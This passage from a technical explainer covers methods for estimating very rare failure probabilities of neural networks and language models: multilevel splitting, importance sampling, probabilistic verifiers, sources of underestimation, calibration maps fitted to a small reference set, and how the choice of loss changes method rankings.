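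These figures leave out the number of steps M, which accounts for most of the computation. At ρ = 0.1, a run to estimate a risk of 10⁻⁶ takes about 6NM passes. The 100,000 passes in the running example would allow 1,000 particles with 16 steps each, or 67 particles with 250 steps each. Sixteen steps may leave the copies too close to the originals. With 67 particles, the error would be about 90% even if the moves were perfect.

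### Splitting on image networks

On the collision-detection network of Webb and colleagues, which has fewer than a hundred units, splitting found failing inputs for all 172 properties that had any, including the eight that plain sampling had missed. It also correctly returned zero for the other 328. A typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

In theory, a larger ρ should reduce the variance, but Webb and colleagues found that it also introduced bias, mostly for the rarer failures. This is probably because a larger ρ means more rounds, and every round adds some error from imperfect moves. They chose ρ = 0.1 as the best compromise.

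They then tested splitting on networks for MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, each with two hidden layers of 256 units. On MNIST, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many inputs per image, needed more steps for comparable results. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes, while 5 × 10⁹ plain passes took about twenty minutes.

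Their largest network was a DenseNet with about two million weights that classified CIFAR-100 images. They used only 300 particles, the most that fitted into memory at once, and each estimate took five to fifteen minutes. Their plain sampling would complete roughly 400,000 to 1.2 million passes in that time, which is four to twelve times the budget in the running example. On that hardware, simulating 200 images would take 17 to 50 hours, and simulating all 10,000 would take one to three and a half months.

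The splitting estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. For the rarest failures on the image networks, there was no independent measurement to compare them with.

In another experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked the risk for 50 digit images while they trained a small network to resist perturbations of up to 0.1 of the pixel range. Training also lowered the risk under noise of up to 0.2, but under noise of up to 0.3 the risk began to rise again after about 20 rounds. Repeated estimates are useful during development, but they multiply the computation.

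### Testing against a limit

Tit and colleagues turn the Last Particle algorithm into a statistical test of whether a risk is below a limit p_c. The developer chooses p_c and an error rate α, and the Poisson result gives a maximum number of rounds m. If the lowest score is still below zero after m rounds, the network passes. A network whose risk is above p_c passes with probability at most α.

With two particles, a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ and an error rate of 1%, the test runs for at most m = 64 rounds. Tit and colleagues typically use about 50 steps to refresh a particle, so the test takes at most about 3,200 passes. Plain sampling would need 4.6 × 10¹⁰ passes without a failure to support the same statement. Tit and colleagues report needing four orders of magnitude fewer passes than the method of Webb and colleagues, but that figure compares single rounds. Webb and colleagues' splitting method with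 ρ = 0.1 reaches 10⁻¹⁰ in about ten rounds rather than 64, so the reduction over a whole run is closer to 3,000-fold.

A test with so few particles rejects many networks that meet the limit. The formulas imply that with two particles, a network has an even chance of passing only if its true risk is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, thousands of times below the limit. With 20 particles, m rises to 512 and a network with a risk of 8 × 10⁻¹² has an even chance. Two particles are also too few for a reference estimate, because the relative error at a risk of 10⁻⁶ would be over 3,000%.

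The stated error rate assumes perfect moves. Tit and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the proposed steps, the thresholds approach their ideal distribution exponentially fast as the number of steps grows. In practice, they choose the number of steps based on the share of proposals the algorithm rejects. They ran the test on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, MNIST and ImageNet, a large photo dataset.

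### Using gradients to guide the moves

Random steps waste passes because most directions lead away from failure. A later paper, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023), uses the network's gradient to choose better ones. Gradient-based moves require a smooth distribution, so the method replaces the hard thresholds with a penalty V(x) for how far the score is below zero. It multiplies the density of D by exp(−βV(x)) and raises β in stages. At β = 0 the particles follow D, and as β grows without limit only failing inputs remain. The product of each stage's average weight is an unbiased estimate of the risk.

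The moves come from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a particle like a ball on a curved surface. The algorithm gives the ball a random push and uses the gradient to follow its path for several steps. Langevin moves are the special case with a single step. Tit and colleagues count each gradient as two passes.

Tit and colleagues tested the method on a linear score, for which they knew the true risk, and ran each setting 200 times. At a risk of 10⁻⁶ and with budgets between roughly 10,000 and 100,000 passes, using gradients reduced the error in small runs but not in larger ones. At 10⁻¹², gradients still helped in larger runs. Hamiltonian moves were no better than the simpler Langevin moves. A linear score is the most favourable case for gradients, because its gradient points straight at the failure region from everywhere. They then compared the methods on MNIST.

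### Importance sampling

Importance sampling doesn't need a series of thresholds. The developer draws inputs from a new density h under which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight that corrects for the change. If f is the original density, then

p = average over h of [1 if the network fails on X, otherwise 0] × f(X)/h(X).

Suppose a flat boundary lies five standard deviations from an image, so the risk is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The developer can move the centre of the noise to the design point, the nearest point on the boundary. Half of the draws then fail, each with a very small weight. About 570 passes give a relative error of 10%, while plain sampling needs 350 million for the same error.

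*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains when this shift is safe. One shifted distribution is enough if the whole failure region lies beyond the plane through the design point. Otherwise the developer needs a mixture of distributions centred on several "dominating points". To find these points for ReLU networks and normal noise, the paper uses an exact optimisation method to find the most probable failing input, excludes everything beyond its plane, and repeats the search on what remains until no failing inputs are left. It proves that the number of passes needed for a given accuracy then doesn't grow exponentially as the failure threshold rises. The optimisation builds on techniques from exact robustness verification, so it is likely to have the same difficulty with large networks.

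Without such a search, the developer has to learn a suitable h from samples. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting "cold start" problem in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*. If failures are very rare, early samples contain none to learn from. They therefore raise a threshold in stages, as splitting does, and fit a mixture of normal distributions to the highest-scoring samples at each stage. They use the result only as a starting point for a more careful fit.

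### Importance sampling on language models

Wu and Hilton apply importance sampling to strings of tokens. Suppose a model outputs the target only if two particular tokens appear in two particular positions, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The target's probability is 10⁻⁶. If a new distribution raises the probability of each token to a half, a quarter of the sampled strings produce the target. Each of these has a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the average over all the sampled strings, with the other strings counting as zero, is still 10⁻⁶.

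Wu and Hilton have two ways of finding a new distribution. In Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, the token in each position stays independent of the others. The new probability of a token v in position i is proportional to

pᵢ(v) × exp(sᵢ(v)/T),

where pᵢ(v) is its original probability and sᵢ(v) estimates how much it raises the target's logit on average. The temperature T controls how far the new distribution moves from the old one. The estimates sᵢ come from gradients averaged over strings from the new distribution, so the new distribution depends on them and they depend on it. The algorithm alternates between updating the two, computes a risk estimate in every round and averages the estimates.

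This works badly if the tokens matter in combination. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens are the same. Tokens sampled independently can't favour matching pairs in general, only one particular pair, which leaves out all the others.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling accounts for combinations of tokens by reweighting whole strings. It makes each string's new probability proportional to its original probability times exp(logit/T), using the target's logit. The algorithm can't sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through strings. At each step it picks a position, computes the gradient there, proposes a replacement token that is likely to raise the logit, and accepts or rejects it. It discards the early part of the walk and averages the weighted results from the rest. The formula gives probabilities only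 up to a constant, which the algorithm must also estimate.

Wu and Hilton tried both methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, again with a budget of 65,536 passes. Each target token needs its own distribution, so the developer can't share these passes between tokens, as Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition allows.

A language model can also fail because it picks its words at random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a method for this case, developed by Angell and colleagues, that keeps the prompt fixed. The method shifts the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweights those answers to estimate how often the original model would give them.

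### Splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu's own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), applies splitting to a language model's activations instead of its input strings. Strings are hard to search because changing a single token can change the output abruptly. Activations are lists of continuous numbers, so the search can take small steps.

The developer records the model's activations on random strings and rescales them, much as in Quadratic Logit Decomposition, then fits a Student-t distribution to each component. This distribution has heavier tails than a normal one, so extreme values are more likely. The particles start from the fitted distribution and pass through rising thresholds of the target's margin. Langevin moves keep them near typical activations, and the algorithm rejects any move that takes the margin below the current threshold. Computing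 a score takes only the model's last step, so the moves don't need full passes through the model.

The estimate is only approximately unbiased because the particles follow the fitted distribution rather than the model's true activations. Even with perfect moves and unlimited particles, the estimate would be the risk under the fit. The fit also treats the components as independent, and Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their method makes this assumption explicit and adjustable but doesn't eliminate it. The shape of the tails matters a lot, and in their tuning experiments a normal fit typically had five times the loss of a Student-t fit.

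GA-AMLS therefore has the same weakness as the parametric methods, and it fits better in the calibration scheme as an estimate to be calibrated than as a reference.

### Verifiers that bound the probability

Probabilistic verifiers compute upper and lower bounds on a probability instead of a single estimate. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) does this for ReLU networks. It starts with two linear functions, one always below the network's output and one always above it. If a positive output means correct behaviour, the probability that the lower function is positive is a lower bound on the probability that the network is correct. The upper function gives an upper bound in the same way.

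These bounds are often too far apart to be useful. When they are, the verifier picks a ReLU unit that could be either on or off and divides the problem into those two cases. Each case has one less source of uncertainty, so its bounds are usually tighter. Adding the bounds from both cases gives new bounds for the whole problem. The verifier repeatedly divides the case with the widest gap between its bounds until the overall bounds establish whether the network meets the required probability. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the procedure always finishes and gives the right answer, provided it computes the probabilities exactly.

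They asked whether networks were correct with at least 95% probability under normal noise, and allowed two minutes per problem. The largest fully connected networks had ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, which amounts to at least ten million weights. The better of their two versions settled 57% of the problems on the MNIST network of this size and all of them on the CIFAR-10 one. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, were harder. The same version settled a third of the problems on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers and 32 channels.

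A requirement of 95% allows a risk of 5%, which is 50,000 times higher than 10⁻⁶. To decide whether a risk is below 10⁻⁶, the verifier would have to reduce the combined gap of all the cases to about that size, which could take many more divisions. Wang and Tsiotras also estimate the probability of each case by plain sampling, because exact calculation is slow for inputs with many dimensions. Their results are therefore statistical certificates instead of proofs, although the confidence was above 99.99% for nearly all problems. Tiny probabilities would also be difficult to estimate by sampling, even though sampling linear functions takes much less computation than running the network.

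A verifier can still help check a simulation. If the verifier's lower bound on an image's risk is above the reference estimate, the reference estimate must be too low.

### Undetected underestimation

Splitting and importance sampling count only the failures that their samples reach. Suppose an image has two failure regions. One has a probability of 10⁻⁷, and scores rise gradually towards it. The other has a probability of 10⁻⁵ but is isolated, with ordinary scores around it. A splitting run with 1,000 particles has about a 1% chance of starting with a particle in the isolated region. Unless a later step happens to land there, the other 99% of runs converge on the gradual region and give an estimate near 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too low.

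Repeating the run is unlikely to reveal the error, because about 90% of the time ten runs would all miss the isolated region and agree closely with one another. Webb and colleagues ran their experiments 30 times and found almost no variation, but such agreement rules out only random error. To check for bias, they compared their results with plain sampling, which was possible on the collision-detection network down to risks of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. In the example here, a million passes of plain sampling would show about ten failures and expose the error.

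Importance sampling can miss a region even when its estimator is unbiased in theory. Suppose an image has two flat boundaries, each five standard deviations away but in opposite directions, and the developer centers the noise on only one of them. The chance that a draw reaches the other boundary is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. If one did, its weight would be around 10¹⁶ and would overwhelm the rest of the sample. These rare, enormous weights make the estimator correct on average, but in practice every run misses the second boundary and gives about half the true risk. The measured variation between draws is small, so the standard error doesn't reveal the problem. Searching for the missing region with gradients may not help, since Lorek and colleagues found that repeated gradient searches could miss relevant regions even in simple settings.

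Weights can also have infinite variance if h is too narrow. For normal noise with variance 1 and a normal h with variance v, the variance of the weights depends on the integral of f²/h. Far from the centre, this ratio behaves like exp(−x² + x²/(2v)), so the integral over an unbounded failure region is finite only if v is above one half. Methods that fit h to observed failures can easily produce a smaller v, because rare failures cluster just beyond the boundary. With the boundary at five standard deviations, the variance of the failing inputs is only about 0.03. Lorek and colleagues prevent this by requiring every component of their mixture to have more than half the original variance in every direction. They caution that a finite variance may still be too large for a stable estimate on a fixed budget. Any finite sample gives a finite standard error, even when the true variance is infinite,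 so the standard error can't be used to detect the problem.

Splitting also gives biased estimates when the particles take too few steps to spread out, a problem called poor mixing. In experiments by Webb and colleagues, the estimates stabilized as the number of steps grew, and rarer failures needed more steps. A developer can double the number of steps and check whether the estimate changes, but this test can't reveal a region that the particles would take far longer to reach.

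Even with perfect moves, splitting usually gives an estimate below the true risk when it has few particles. The average is still correct because occasional large overestimates balance the many small underestimates. Tit and colleagues call this pattern a well-known feature of rare-event simulation. According to the Poisson result, the median estimate of a 10⁻⁶ risk is about 7% too low with 100 particles and about half the true value with ten. With two particles it is 7 × 10⁻⁹, less than a hundredth of the true value.

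Parulekar and Liu found that Wu and Hilton's two importance samplers often returned zero, the most extreme underestimate, for the rarest tokens because they never found a string that produced the target. The rule of three doesn't give an upper limit in these cases because the samplers didn't draw their strings from D. GA-AMLS avoids most of these zeros, but some of its estimates were far too low, most visibly for random hexadecimal strings. Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to the tails of the fitted distribution, not to poor mixing.

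Exhaustive plain sampling avoids all these biases, and Wu and Hilton used it for their reference values. They ran each model on 2³² random strings, about 4.3 billion, from each of eight input distributions. This was feasible because the models were small and each set of strings could be used for every target token. But a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in such a sample, so its reference value would have a relative error of nearly 50%.

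## Learning the map from cheap estimates to true risks

After the simulations, the developer in the running example has a cheap estimate q for all 10,000 images and a reference estimate r for 200 of them, the calibration images. The developer next fits the calibration map f, which predicts the risk from q. The residual of a calibration image is ln r − ln f(q), the gap between reference and prediction on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of the residuals, s, measures the typical error of the predictions. With s = 1, a typical prediction is off by a factor of 2.7, and with s = 2.3, by a factor of ten, or one decade.

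### Three forms of the map

The simplest useful map is a straight line between the logarithms of the two risks:

ln f(q) = ln a + c ln q, which is the same as f(q) = a·q^c.

The number a corrects a constant error factor, and c lets that factor vary with how rare the failure is. With a = 1 and c = 1.1, a cheap estimate of 10⁻³ becomes 5 × 10⁻⁴, and one of 10⁻⁶ becomes 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The line is accurate only if the error factor changes by the same ratio with each tenfold change in risk.

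A second form of the map uses the reliability index, b, which is the number of standard deviations to failure. The developer converts each estimate q to b = −Φ⁻¹(q), does the same with the references, fits a straight line between the two sets of indices and converts the result back to a probability with Φ. This suits parametric estimates because their errors often arise in b. Bishop's method for slopes is an example, though two soils are limited evidence. It underestimates the failure probability by a factor of 2.6 in the weak soil and 8.3 in the stronger one, but the errors in b are similar, about 0.50 and 0.58. Subtracting 0.50 from b in the stronger soil would leave the estimated probability about a quarter too low, while multiplying the probability by 2.6 would leave it at less than a third of the reference value.

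The two lines usually give similar answers within the range of the calibration set. If the true index is always 0.25 above the estimated one, a line in log risk that fits perfectly at b = 2 and b = 3 underestimates the risk at b = 5 by only 19%.

The third form is a monotone step function, which assumes only that the true risk never falls as the cheap estimate q rises. The developer sorts the calibration images by q and, wherever the reference falls from one image to the next, replaces both references with their average, repeating this until no falls remain. The resulting function can follow any rising curve, but it is flat beyond the last calibration image at either end, so it does not help with images whose q is lower than any in the calibration set.

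The weaker assumption requires more calibration images. Suppose the images are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over four decades. The standard error of a fitted log line is then about s/√n in the middle of the range and 2s/√n at the ends. With s = 1, a hundred images give an error of about 20% at the ends. A staircase with one step per half decade has eight steps and needs 25 images per step for the same error, or 200 in total. Even then, the true risk can vary by a factor of three within one step. If s is a full decade, the line needs about 530 images and the staircase about 1,060, so the developer's 200 would not be enough for either.

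### Predicting a mean instead of a median

When a developer fits a line to log risks, converting its predictions back to risks introduces a systematic error. *Mean Bias Correction*, a page of Stat-Ease's statistical software documentation, explains that the mean on the transformed scale becomes the median on the original one. Suppose two images have the same cheap estimate but true risks of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. The mean of their log risks corresponds to a risk of 10⁻⁶, but their mean risk is 5.05 × 10⁻⁶.

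In general, the true risk is f(q)·e^ε, where ε is the residual with mean zero. The mean risk of images with the same q is therefore

f(q) × E[e^ε], which equals f(q) × exp(s²/2) if the residuals are normal.

The factor is 1.65 for s = 1 and about 14 for a residual of one decade. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) gives this derivation and adds that E[e^ε] is at least 1 whatever the distribution of the residuals. Without the correction, the predictions are therefore too low on average.

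The median is a fair guess at the risk of one image, equally likely to be too high or too low. The developer needs the factor only when averaging the risk over all 10,000 images, which requires the mean. With residuals of one decade, using medians would make that average 14 times too low.

The factor is this large because a few images account for most of the risk. If the residuals are normal with a standard deviation of one decade, half of the average risk comes from the 1% of images furthest above the line, and a calibration set of 200 images contains about two of them.

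The formula exp(s²/2) also depends on the residuals being normal. In the example of the two images, where the standard deviation is exactly one decade, the formula gives a factor of 14, but the right factor is 5.05. *Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes* (2026), a paper on estimating treatment effects, warns of "severe misspecification scale bias" from the normal formula, because outliers inflate s², which inflates every prediction. It uses Duan's 1983 smearing correction, which averages e^ε over the observed residuals and doesn't assume they follow a particular distribution.

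Smearing is much noisier when the residuals are wide. If they are normal, 200 calibration images determine the smearing factor to within about 9% for s = 1. For a residual of one decade, the relative standard error rises to about 100%, because the result depends on whether the sample includes those two or so extreme images. The normal formula would have an error of roughly 30%. So the developer has to choose between the normal formula, which could be badly biased, and smearing, which could give a factor that is off by its own size. *Estimating constituent loads* (Cohn, DeLong and colleagues, 1989), a study of how much material rivers carry, recommends a third correction that stays unbiased in small samples, but only if the log-linear model is correct.

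Using a single factor for all images also assumes that the residuals are fully independent of q, which *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias* (2026) notes is a requirement of Duan's correction. This assumption will often be false, because cheap estimates are usually less accurate for rarer failures. Suppose half of the calibration images have common failures and s = 0.5, while the other half have rare ones and s = 2. The right factors are 1.13 and 7.4, but smearing over all the images gives about 4.3. The predictions for the common failures, which dominate the average risk, are then almost four times too high. *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) reports that such an error can persist however large the sample is. It fits the factor as a function of the predictor instead, which requires still more calibration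 images.

The developer can also avoid the conversion. *The Generalized Oaxaca-Blinder Estimator* (2020) recommends a second regression, on the original scale, with the converted predictions as its input. Partha (2010), writing on a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, prefers fitting the curve a·q^c directly to the untransformed values, which makes later correction unnecessary. Both methods target the mean, but they still need enough images from the extreme 1% to estimate it well.

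### Noise and zeros in the calibration set

Random error in the cheap estimates flattens the fitted line. When an image has an unusually low q, the cause is often partly random error in its 100 passes, and its true risk is likely to be closer to those of the other images. For an image with b = 5, the standard error of 0.37 in b corresponds to an error of about 1.9 in ln q. If the true risks of the images have a standard deviation of one decade, this error alone would reduce the fitted slope from 1 to about 0.6.

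That flatter slope is right for predicting the true risks of other images from equally noisy estimates. It becomes wrong if the developer later computes the estimates with 10,000 passes per image, because the noise then almost disappears and the slope should be close to 1. The developer has to fit a new map whenever the estimator or the amount of compute it uses changes.

Noise in the reference estimates mostly adds scatter around the line without changing its slope. But it flattens the slope if the developer swaps the axes and fits the cheap estimates as a function of the references. Scatter plots in papers often have this orientation, with the truth on the horizontal axis. Inverting the flattened line to get a map makes the map too steep.

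Reference noise can also flatten the map if the developer drops references of zero because they have no logarithm. Suppose the reference for an image with a risk of 10⁻⁶ comes from 100,000 plain passes. That reference is usually zero, and otherwise at least 10⁻⁵. Without the zeros, every remaining reference for such images is at least ten times too high, which raises the fitted line at the low-risk end.

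Replacing zeros with a small fixed number is not a good solution either, because the slope then depends on an arbitrary choice. Chemists have the same problem with concentrations below the detection limit of their instruments. Helsel and Cohn (1988), in *Estimation of descriptive statistics for multiply censored water quality data*, advise against substitution and find that "less than" values, used properly, often contain nearly as much information as measured ones. Statisticians call such values censored. If a splitting run stops at a minimum L and returns zero, the developer can record the risk as "below L" and choose the map and s that make the whole calibration set most probable. In that calculation

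- a measured reference r contributes the normal density of its residual, φ((ln r − ln f(q))/s)/s, where φ is the standard normal density
- a censored one contributes Φ((ln L − ln f(q))/s), the probability that its value would fall below L.

An image whose predicted risk is already far below L hardly affects the fit, while one whose predicted risk is far above L pulls the line down. The method assumes normal residuals, and Helsel and Cohn found that such maximum-likelihood methods are more sensitive to a wrong distribution than methods based on probability plots.

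Censoring requires a real upper limit. A zero from an importance sampler doesn't provide one, so the developer should treat that reference as missing. Zeros among the cheap estimates need different treatment because those estimates are the input to the map. The map can't distinguish between items with q = 0, so the best it can do is give them all the same risk.

### The language-model benchmark

Wu and Hilton give the best worked example of a calibration map for rare failures of neural networks. Their eight distributions of random input strings include hexadecimal characters, Python code, and English and Spanish words. For each of the three models and each distribution, they used the exhaustive sample of 4.3 billion strings to find the tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then picked 256 at random. The two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens for hexadecimal strings,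 so Wu and Hilton used all of those.

Plain sampling would almost never produce any of these tokens within each method's budget of about 65,536 passes. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and ran them on the other four only after finishing development, to avoid tailoring the methods to the test. The results were similar on both halves.

Many of the estimates were zero, which their loss function can't handle, so they corrected every estimate before scoring it. The correction was

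f(q) = a·q^c + p₀,

a straight line in log risk plus a small constant p₀. The constant hardly affects larger estimates, while an estimate of zero becomes p₀. They chose a, c and p₀ to minimise the loss, separately for each method and input distribution.

The Gaussian Logit Difference, which fits a normal distribution to the margin, had its own correction. Apart from a small adjustment to the standard deviation, it has the form

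f = exp(k₀ − k₁b²) + p₀,

where b is again the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero. Setting k₁ = ½ keeps the shape of the normal tail, and any other value stretches or shrinks b by a constant ratio. This is therefore close to the map on the reliability-index scale.

A fit scored on its own data looks more accurate than it is. To prevent this, Wu and Hilton used leave-one-out scoring. They fitted the correction on 255 tokens, scored it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every token. Each score therefore applies to a map fitted on 255 calibration items, a little more than the 200 in the running example.

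Wu and Hilton measured errors with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the corrected estimate. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two and is zero for a perfect estimate. The table gives its average over the eight distributions. The last column shows the typical factor by which an estimate is wrong. It is computed from the squared errors in log probability, which they also report, after a correction fitted to that loss.

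| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 13.5 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 8.5 |
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 5.9 |
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5.8 |

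The Gaussian method's loss was only about 5% lower than that of the best constant, which guesses the same probability for every token, and in two of the 24 combinations of model and distribution it was higher. The method had the most flexible correction in the benchmark and 255 true values to fit it to, but a calibration map f can only rescale the information in the estimate q. If two tokens have the same q but very different risks, any f gives them the same prediction. When q is only weakly related to the risk, the best map is nearly flat.

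Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which recombines recorded activations, did better on average, but its results varied by input distribution. On the four-layer model, its loss was 42% below the constant's for English words, but less than 5% below it for hexadecimal strings, CamelCase code and a prompt made of letter-and-word pairs. A developer can't assume that such an estimator will be informative on one distribution because it calibrates well on another.

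The two importance samplers performed best, and Metropolis–Hastings was the better of the two on the largest model. Wu and Hilton suggest this may be because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The samplers are less suitable as low-compute estimates because they can't share passes between tokens. Even after calibration, their predictions were typically wrong by a factor of almost six.

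### Can a small reference set replace the known truths?

Parulekar and Liu object that nobody could use this correction in practice, because it requires the true probabilities that the developer is trying to find. They accept that any benchmark needs true values for scoring, but think that using them to change the estimates first gives a misleading picture of how the methods would perform in deployment.

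The calibration scheme suggests that the developer needs the true risk for only a few items. The number of items is not the main difficulty, because fitting three parameters on n items raises the squared log error by roughly 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 items and 15% for 20. If the items are representative, Wu and Hilton's results would probably have been similar with a small fraction of their true values.

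The amount of computation is a bigger problem for the reply, at least on this benchmark. The tokens share one set of strings, so measuring only 20 of them to the same accuracy would have taken the same 4.3 billion passes, 65,536 times as many as each method was allowed. A small reference set saves computation only when each item needs its own simulation, as images with separate noise distributions do.

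For tokens, the developer would therefore need a rare-event method that can measure a few of them with fewer passes. The importance samplers are the obvious candidates, but they often return zero for the rarest tokens. Without those, the calibration set would contain only tokens whose triggering strings are easy to find, and the estimates being calibrated might have different errors for the rest. The fit also can't reveal bias in the references. If the simulation misses a second failure region and every reference is half the true risk as a result, the map halves all its predictions and the residuals look as small as before.

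Better simulation methods may make the reply more convincing for larger models. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's randomly generated answers show a rare behaviour in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model and use its internal activations to periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare behaviour. In their experiments on small and modern large models, this was more efficient and more reliable than plain sampling. A developer could use such estimates as references for a few prompts.

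A developer could also calibrate on less rare tokens. Parulekar and Liu tuned their splitting method, GA-AMLS, on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which plain sampling can measure with modest compute. The same tokens could supply true values for fitting a map, but the developer would then have to extrapolate the map to rarer tokens.

The objection holds for Wu and Hilton's scores, which show what each method could achieve with true values that a developer wouldn't have. It doesn't rule out calibration with simulated references, but neither paper tested a map fitted to a small set of them, so this reply has no experimental support.

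### How the choice of loss changes the ranking

To fit a map or compare estimators, the developer has to decide how bad each error is. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that makes this decision explicit, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. With p as the true risk and q as the estimate, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to q.

The integral adds up the distance between t and the true risk as t moves from the true risk to the estimate, and the denominator gives more weight to small t. A larger α therefore raises the penalty for estimates that are too low. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive the same penalty. The factor in front makes a tenfold error count about equally at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and the small shift ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Without the shift, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 0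 gives half the squared error divided by p².

The table shows the penalties for a true risk of 10⁻⁶ under the two shifts in Parulekar and Liu's main comparison. Dividing the squared error by p² puts it on a comparable scale.

| Loss | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Squared error in log risk | 5.3 | 5.3 | infinite |
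| Itakura–Saito | 1.4 | 6.7 | infinite |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | about 1,070 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | about 3 million |

Squared error is unsuitable for rare failures because it hardly penalises an estimate of zero. Unless it is divided by p², where p is the true failure probability, the same relative error also counts 10⁸ times as much at p = 10⁻⁵ as at p = 10⁻⁹, so a few of the more common failures would determine the result.

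Squared error in log risk penalises overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally, but like the fitted log line, it leads to estimates that are too low. When the risk is uncertain, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is the exponential of the mean log risk, which is below the mean risk. The other losses in the table are proper scoring rules, for which the best estimate is the mean risk, so a map that minimises the Itakura–Saito loss needs no correction factor of exp(s²/2). For the curve a·q^c, minimising this loss is the same as standard gamma regression with a log link, one of the models that Partha's advice covers.

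Wu and Hilton's results for the constant guess provide a check on the formula exp(s²/2), which gives the ratio of the mean to the geometric mean when log risks are normally distributed with variance s². The best constant under the Itakura–Saito loss is the mean probability, and its loss is the logarithm of that ratio. The loss averages 2.57 over the three models, so the ratio is about 13. The best constant under squared log error has an error of 6.77, and using this as s² gives a ratio of about 30, more than twice the measured one. The formula overestimates the ratio because the benchmark has no tokens with probabilities above 10⁻⁵, while a normal distribution of log risks would include some.

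Parulekar and Liu scored the uncorrected estimates on the same models and input distributions. They also fixed a bug in Wu and Hilton's code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results. The table shows the average losses.

| α | Layers | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | GA-AMLS | Independent Token Gradient | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 67 | 17 | 225 | 456 |
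| 1.5 | 2 | 54 | 51 | 443 | 453 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 47 | 28 | 707 | 380 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.9 | 670 | 84,000 | 312,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 2,000 | 20,500 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 860 | 4,500 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

The importance samplers were the best methods after Wu and Hilton's correction, but they are now by far the worst. This is probably mostly because of their zeros, which the correction had replaced with p₀. Their losses depend heavily on ε, which sets the penalty for a zero, but the two leading methods kept the same order for most of the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu tried.

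Which of those two does better depends on α. GA-AMLS does better at α = 1.5, though only narrowly on the two-layer model, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better at α = 2. This is because Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, while GA-AMLS has less bias but sometimes gives estimates that are far too low. As an invented example, suppose one method always overestimates by a factor of 20, and another overestimates by a factor of 10 half the time and underestimates by a factor of 10 the other half. At α = 2, which is the Itakura–Saito loss, the first method has a loss of 2.0 and the second 4.1. At α = 1.5, the losses are 5.4 and 3.0, so the second method does better.

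Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on its use. They suggest α = 1.5 for neutral comparisons and between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risks, where many false alarms are acceptable if they prevent a missed danger. The advantage of GA-AMLS at α = 1.5 depends on how rare the tokens are. For tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, Quadratic Logit Decomposition was better on the two larger models. When Parulekar and Liu removed the rarest tokens, whose reference values are the noisiest, GA-AMLS was no longer the best on every model.

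A constant bias doesn't matter to a developer who intends to calibrate. In the invented example, dividing the first method's estimates by 20 makes them perfect under every loss, but no map can correct the second method's estimates, because nothing in them indicates which ones are too high. The spread of the errors across items is therefore a better guide than the raw loss for choosing a method to calibrate. Parulekar and Liu measured this spread by running both methods five times on the same tokens. The standard deviation across tokens was 0.6 to 1.8 decades for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 0.7 to 3.1 decades for GA-AMLS. Random variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance, so more runs would hardly have reduced the spread. GA-AMLS also took 300 to 400 times as long per token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition therefore looks like the better input for a calibration map,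 even where GA-AMLS gives the better raw estimate.

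## Correcting the average with differences, ratios and control variates

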